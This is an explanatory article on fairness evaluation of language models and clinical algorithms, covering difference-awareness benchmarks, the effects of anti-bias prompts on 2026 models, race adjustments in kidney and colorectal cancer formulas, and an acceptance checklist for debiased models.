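On the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, let A be the number the model answers correctly, B the number where it picks the wrong group, and C the number where it treats the groups alike. On the other 1,000, let D and E be the numbers where it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two scores are

DiffAware = A/(A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A/(A + D + E)

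DiffAware is the share of needed distinctions that a model makes. CtxtAware compares those correct distinctions with the unneeded ones, so it falls when a model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. A perfect model scores 1 on both, and random guessing scores about a third.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer adds a prompt telling a model to avoid bias.

| | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
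|---|---|---|
| Needed distinctions made, out of 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Unneeded distinctions made, out of 1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| DiffAware | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| CtxtAware | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on equal-treatment questions | 80% | 96% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 75% | 63% |

The prompt prevents 160 unneeded distinctions but also removes 400 needed ones. A test made up only of equal-treatment questions would show only the improvement. CtxtAware rises too, because the model now makes few distinctions and a larger share of them are needed.

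Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored a near-perfect 0.95 or more on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general-knowledge exam had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

The researchers also tried four anti-bias prompts on three of the larger models. The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every comparison, with the largest drops on normative questions. They also made some correct factual answers wrong. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise group differences raised DiffAware on normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware. General instructions in either direction changed how often a model distinguished between groups but did not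 make it better at judging when to do so.

### Results for 2026 models

Newer models still miss many needed distinctions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a sample of the questions. The 22 prompt formats differed only in how they laid out the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. The table shows the lowest and highest score across the formats.

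| Topic | GPT-5.5, DiffAware | GPT-5.5, CtxtAware | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DiffAware | Claude Sonnet 4.6, CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religions of countries | 0.20–0.30 | 0.22–0.37 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.31–0.44 |
| Groups in occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.50–0.75 |
| American law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Religious asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.54–0.78 | 0.60–0.74 | 0.57–0.64 |
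| Harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Harmful remarks | 0.26–0.55 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.34–0.58 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Affirmative action in jobs | 0.70–0.88 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.62–0.72 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.78–0.95 |

On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 makes few of the needed distinctions and almost no unneeded ones, as the invented model did after its prompt. The low scores on religion may instead reflect missing knowledge, because a model may not know the figures needed to answer questions such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010.

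The wide ranges are also a problem for the test. For a typical model and topic, the prompt format accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in DiffAware, and random differences between repeated runs accounted for the rest. The variation is sometimes small, as with GPT-5.5 on occupations, but Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.83 on affirmative action. A developer who tests a model before and after debiasing, but changes the prompt format in between, could mistake the effect of the format for the effect of debiasing.

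Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested three other recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the four normative benchmarks. Only one of the twelve DiffAware scores was above 0.75. They then asked each question again, using two anti-bias instructions and one plain repetition, and averaged the results. DiffAware fell in ten of the twelve cases. Because the average includes the plain repetition, it does not isolate the effect of the anti-bias wording.

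They also tried a two-stage prompt, which made the model decide whether group membership was relevant before it answered. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on affirmative action.

| | DiffAware | CtxtAware | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 0.77 | 0.58 | 60.4% |
| Asked again (average of three prompts) | 0.25 | 0.88 | 57.7% |
| Two-stage prompt | 0.90 | 0.51 | 51.9% |

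The second row shows the invented example's pattern in real results. DiffAware fell by 52 points and CtxtAware rose by 30, while overall accuracy changed by less than 3 points. CtxtAware also rose on cultural appropriation, but it fell on the two benchmarks about harm.

The third row shows the opposite mistake. The two-stage prompt gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. But on affirmative action, the prompt mostly made GPT-5.6 Luna distinguish between groups whether or not the case called for it. Its scores imply that it favoured one group in about 860 of the 1,000 cases that called for equal treatment. When the researchers supplied the correct first-stage decision, accuracy rose from 51.9 to 85.9 per cent, so the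 model's main difficulty on this topic was recognising which cases called for a distinction.

### Who decides which distinctions are needed

The normative benchmarks count some disputed opinions as correct. The one on affirmative action rests on the view that employers should make extra efforts for under-represented groups to make up for past discrimination. The two on harm rest on the view that a stereotype about a marginalised group does more damage than the same claim about a dominant one. Someone who believes employers should never consider race would regard a low score on the affirmative action benchmark as a good result.

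Wang and colleagues reply that they state the value behind each benchmark, so users can choose the benchmarks whose values they accept, and they advise against averaging the eight scores. They argue that a score describes how a model behaves, and that readers can use this information without sharing the value. They also point out that equal-treatment tests contain values too, such as DiscrimEval's assumption about dating. This is a good defence of using the benchmarks to describe models. But a company that trains or selects a model to raise its score adopts the value behind that score, and should be ready to defend it.

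In two of the benchmarks, a model can also separate the two kinds of question by an unintended clue. In the affirmative action benchmark, the questions that call for different treatment concern jobs that pay at least 25 per cent more than the median wage, while the others concern jobs that pay at least 15 per cent less. A model could sort them by pay without knowing which groups are under-represented. In the benchmark on harmful remarks, one set comes from a collection of offensive posts and the other consists of harmless sentences about people. A high CtxtAware score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model understands when group differences matter.

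### Training for equal treatment only where it is wanted

If a single instruction cannot teach a model when to make a distinction, a developer can try using examples. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the two prompts should get the same answer, needed different answers, or could reasonably get either.

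In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on a mixture of prompts, but pushed for equal treatment only on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer. Suppose one version of a question mentions a woman and the other a man. The method takes the model's answers to the man's version, changes words such as "he" to "she", and has a reward model score them as answers to the woman's version. If their average score differs from the average for the original answers to the woman's version, training reduces the gap. The method also makes the same comparison in the other direction. It scores both sets of answers under the same prompt because a reward model may score an identical answer differently depending on whether the prompt mentions a man or a woman.

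The results depended on the test. Three language models judged free-text answers to questions that called for different treatment. Their ratings stayed close to the starting level with the new method but fell with ordinary training. On multiple-choice questions of the same kind, from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, the model gave fewer correct answers after the new method than after ordinary training. The judges often gave identical ratings, but their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, so neither result settles whether the useful distinctions survived.

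Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are open to dispute. The labels determine what the model learns to ignore, so developers who use the method need to review them as carefully as any other training labels.

### Race in medical formulas

Medicine is the hardest case because both using race and ignoring it can deprive patients of care. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, with higher levels suggesting weaker kidneys. Black Americans had higher average levels, and the developers of a widely used formula attributed this to greater muscle mass. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that the formula raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16 per cent, which delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants.

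Suppose a clinic refers patients for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get an adjusted estimate of 20.9 and have to wait, while a white patient with the same blood test result, age and sex would be referred. In 2020, the US Congress asked a federal health agency to review the use of race in health care algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that does not include race.

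Critics and defenders of race adjustments disagree about whether other formulas should follow, and *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) sets out their arguments. Critics object to judging a patient by the average of a group. They also say that race is a social category whose links with health reflect racism and inequality, so including it in a formula can make it look like a biological cause. Defenders reply that leaving race out can make predictions less accurate for everyone, and that minority patients may lose the most when their outlook differs from the average.

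*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) provides evidence for the defenders of race adjustment. The study used records of 77,836 adults, mostly in the southeastern United States, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report one (5.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent) and more likely not to know, even though slightly more of them developed the cancer. This suggests that Black participants' records probably missed more real family histories.

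The researchers compared a model without race with one that could give family history a different weight for each group.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a recorded family history on the odds of cancer, white participants | × 1.26 | × 1.80 |
| The same effect, Black participants | × 1.26 | × 1.02 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |
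| Ranking accuracy for Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |

The model without race had to use a compromise that suited neither group. It also predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for white ones, while the model with race was better calibrated for both. If doctors offered screening to the half with the highest predicted risk, removing race would reduce the number of Black people they screened. Ranking accuracy barely changed, so including race helped almost entirely by making the predicted risk levels more accurate and changing who crossed the screening threshold.

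Group membership can improve the prediction here even if the groups do not differ biologically, as it can for the lender who measures one group less precisely. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher risk among Black participants partly to unequal screening, access to care and environments. They caution that race adjustments can fail in other settings, for instance when the label is biased, and say that improving the medical data is the better remedy.

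The two cases are consistent. Both formulas use race to compensate for an imperfect measurement, but the kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care, while the cancer adjustment would send more of them for screening. People who object in principle to judging patients by group will object to both. For everyone else, the decision depends on whether an adjustment makes estimates of patients' health more accurate, who gains or loses care, and whether a better measurement could make race unnecessary.

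### Fixes that fail at another hospital

A model that passes every check where it was developed can still fail elsewhere. Medical imaging models can infer a patient's demographic group from a chest X-ray and may use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied such shortcuts in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including chest X-rays from six collections around the world. Methods that removed the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals.

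Setting a separate threshold for each group can remove a gap in error rates at one hospital but create one at another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at the first hospital, patients with a disease have an average score of 0.6 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The developer sets the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.4, so the model misses 16 per cent of the sick patients in each group. At a second hospital, with different scanners, sick patients average 0.6 in both groups. The same thresholds now miss 16 per cent of them in group 0 and only 2 per cent in group 1, whereas a single threshold would miss the same share of both.

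Yang and colleagues also found that the models whose representations contained the least demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. So if two models are equally fair at the original site, a developer has some reason to prefer the one from which a probe can recover less demographic information. This is only a tendency across models, so it does not replace testing at the new site.

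### An acceptance checklist

Before putting a debiased model into use, a developer can work through these steps:

1. List the cases in which group membership should affect the answer and those in which it should not. Record the fact or value behind each choice, and have someone outside the development team review the list.
2. Decide in advance how many needed distinctions the model may lose.
3. Test the original and the debiased model on both kinds of case. Report the counts as well as the scores, separately for each topic.
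4. Use the same set of prompt formats for both models, and include free-text answers if users will see them.
5. For predictions about people, check calibration in each group and count who crosses the decision threshold. Compare the results with a measure of the outcome that does not share the label's faults.
6. Repeat the tests with data from every new site, and again whenever the model, the prompt or the population changes.
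7. If the model fails, return to the previous version or choose another method, and do not lower the standard set in step 2.
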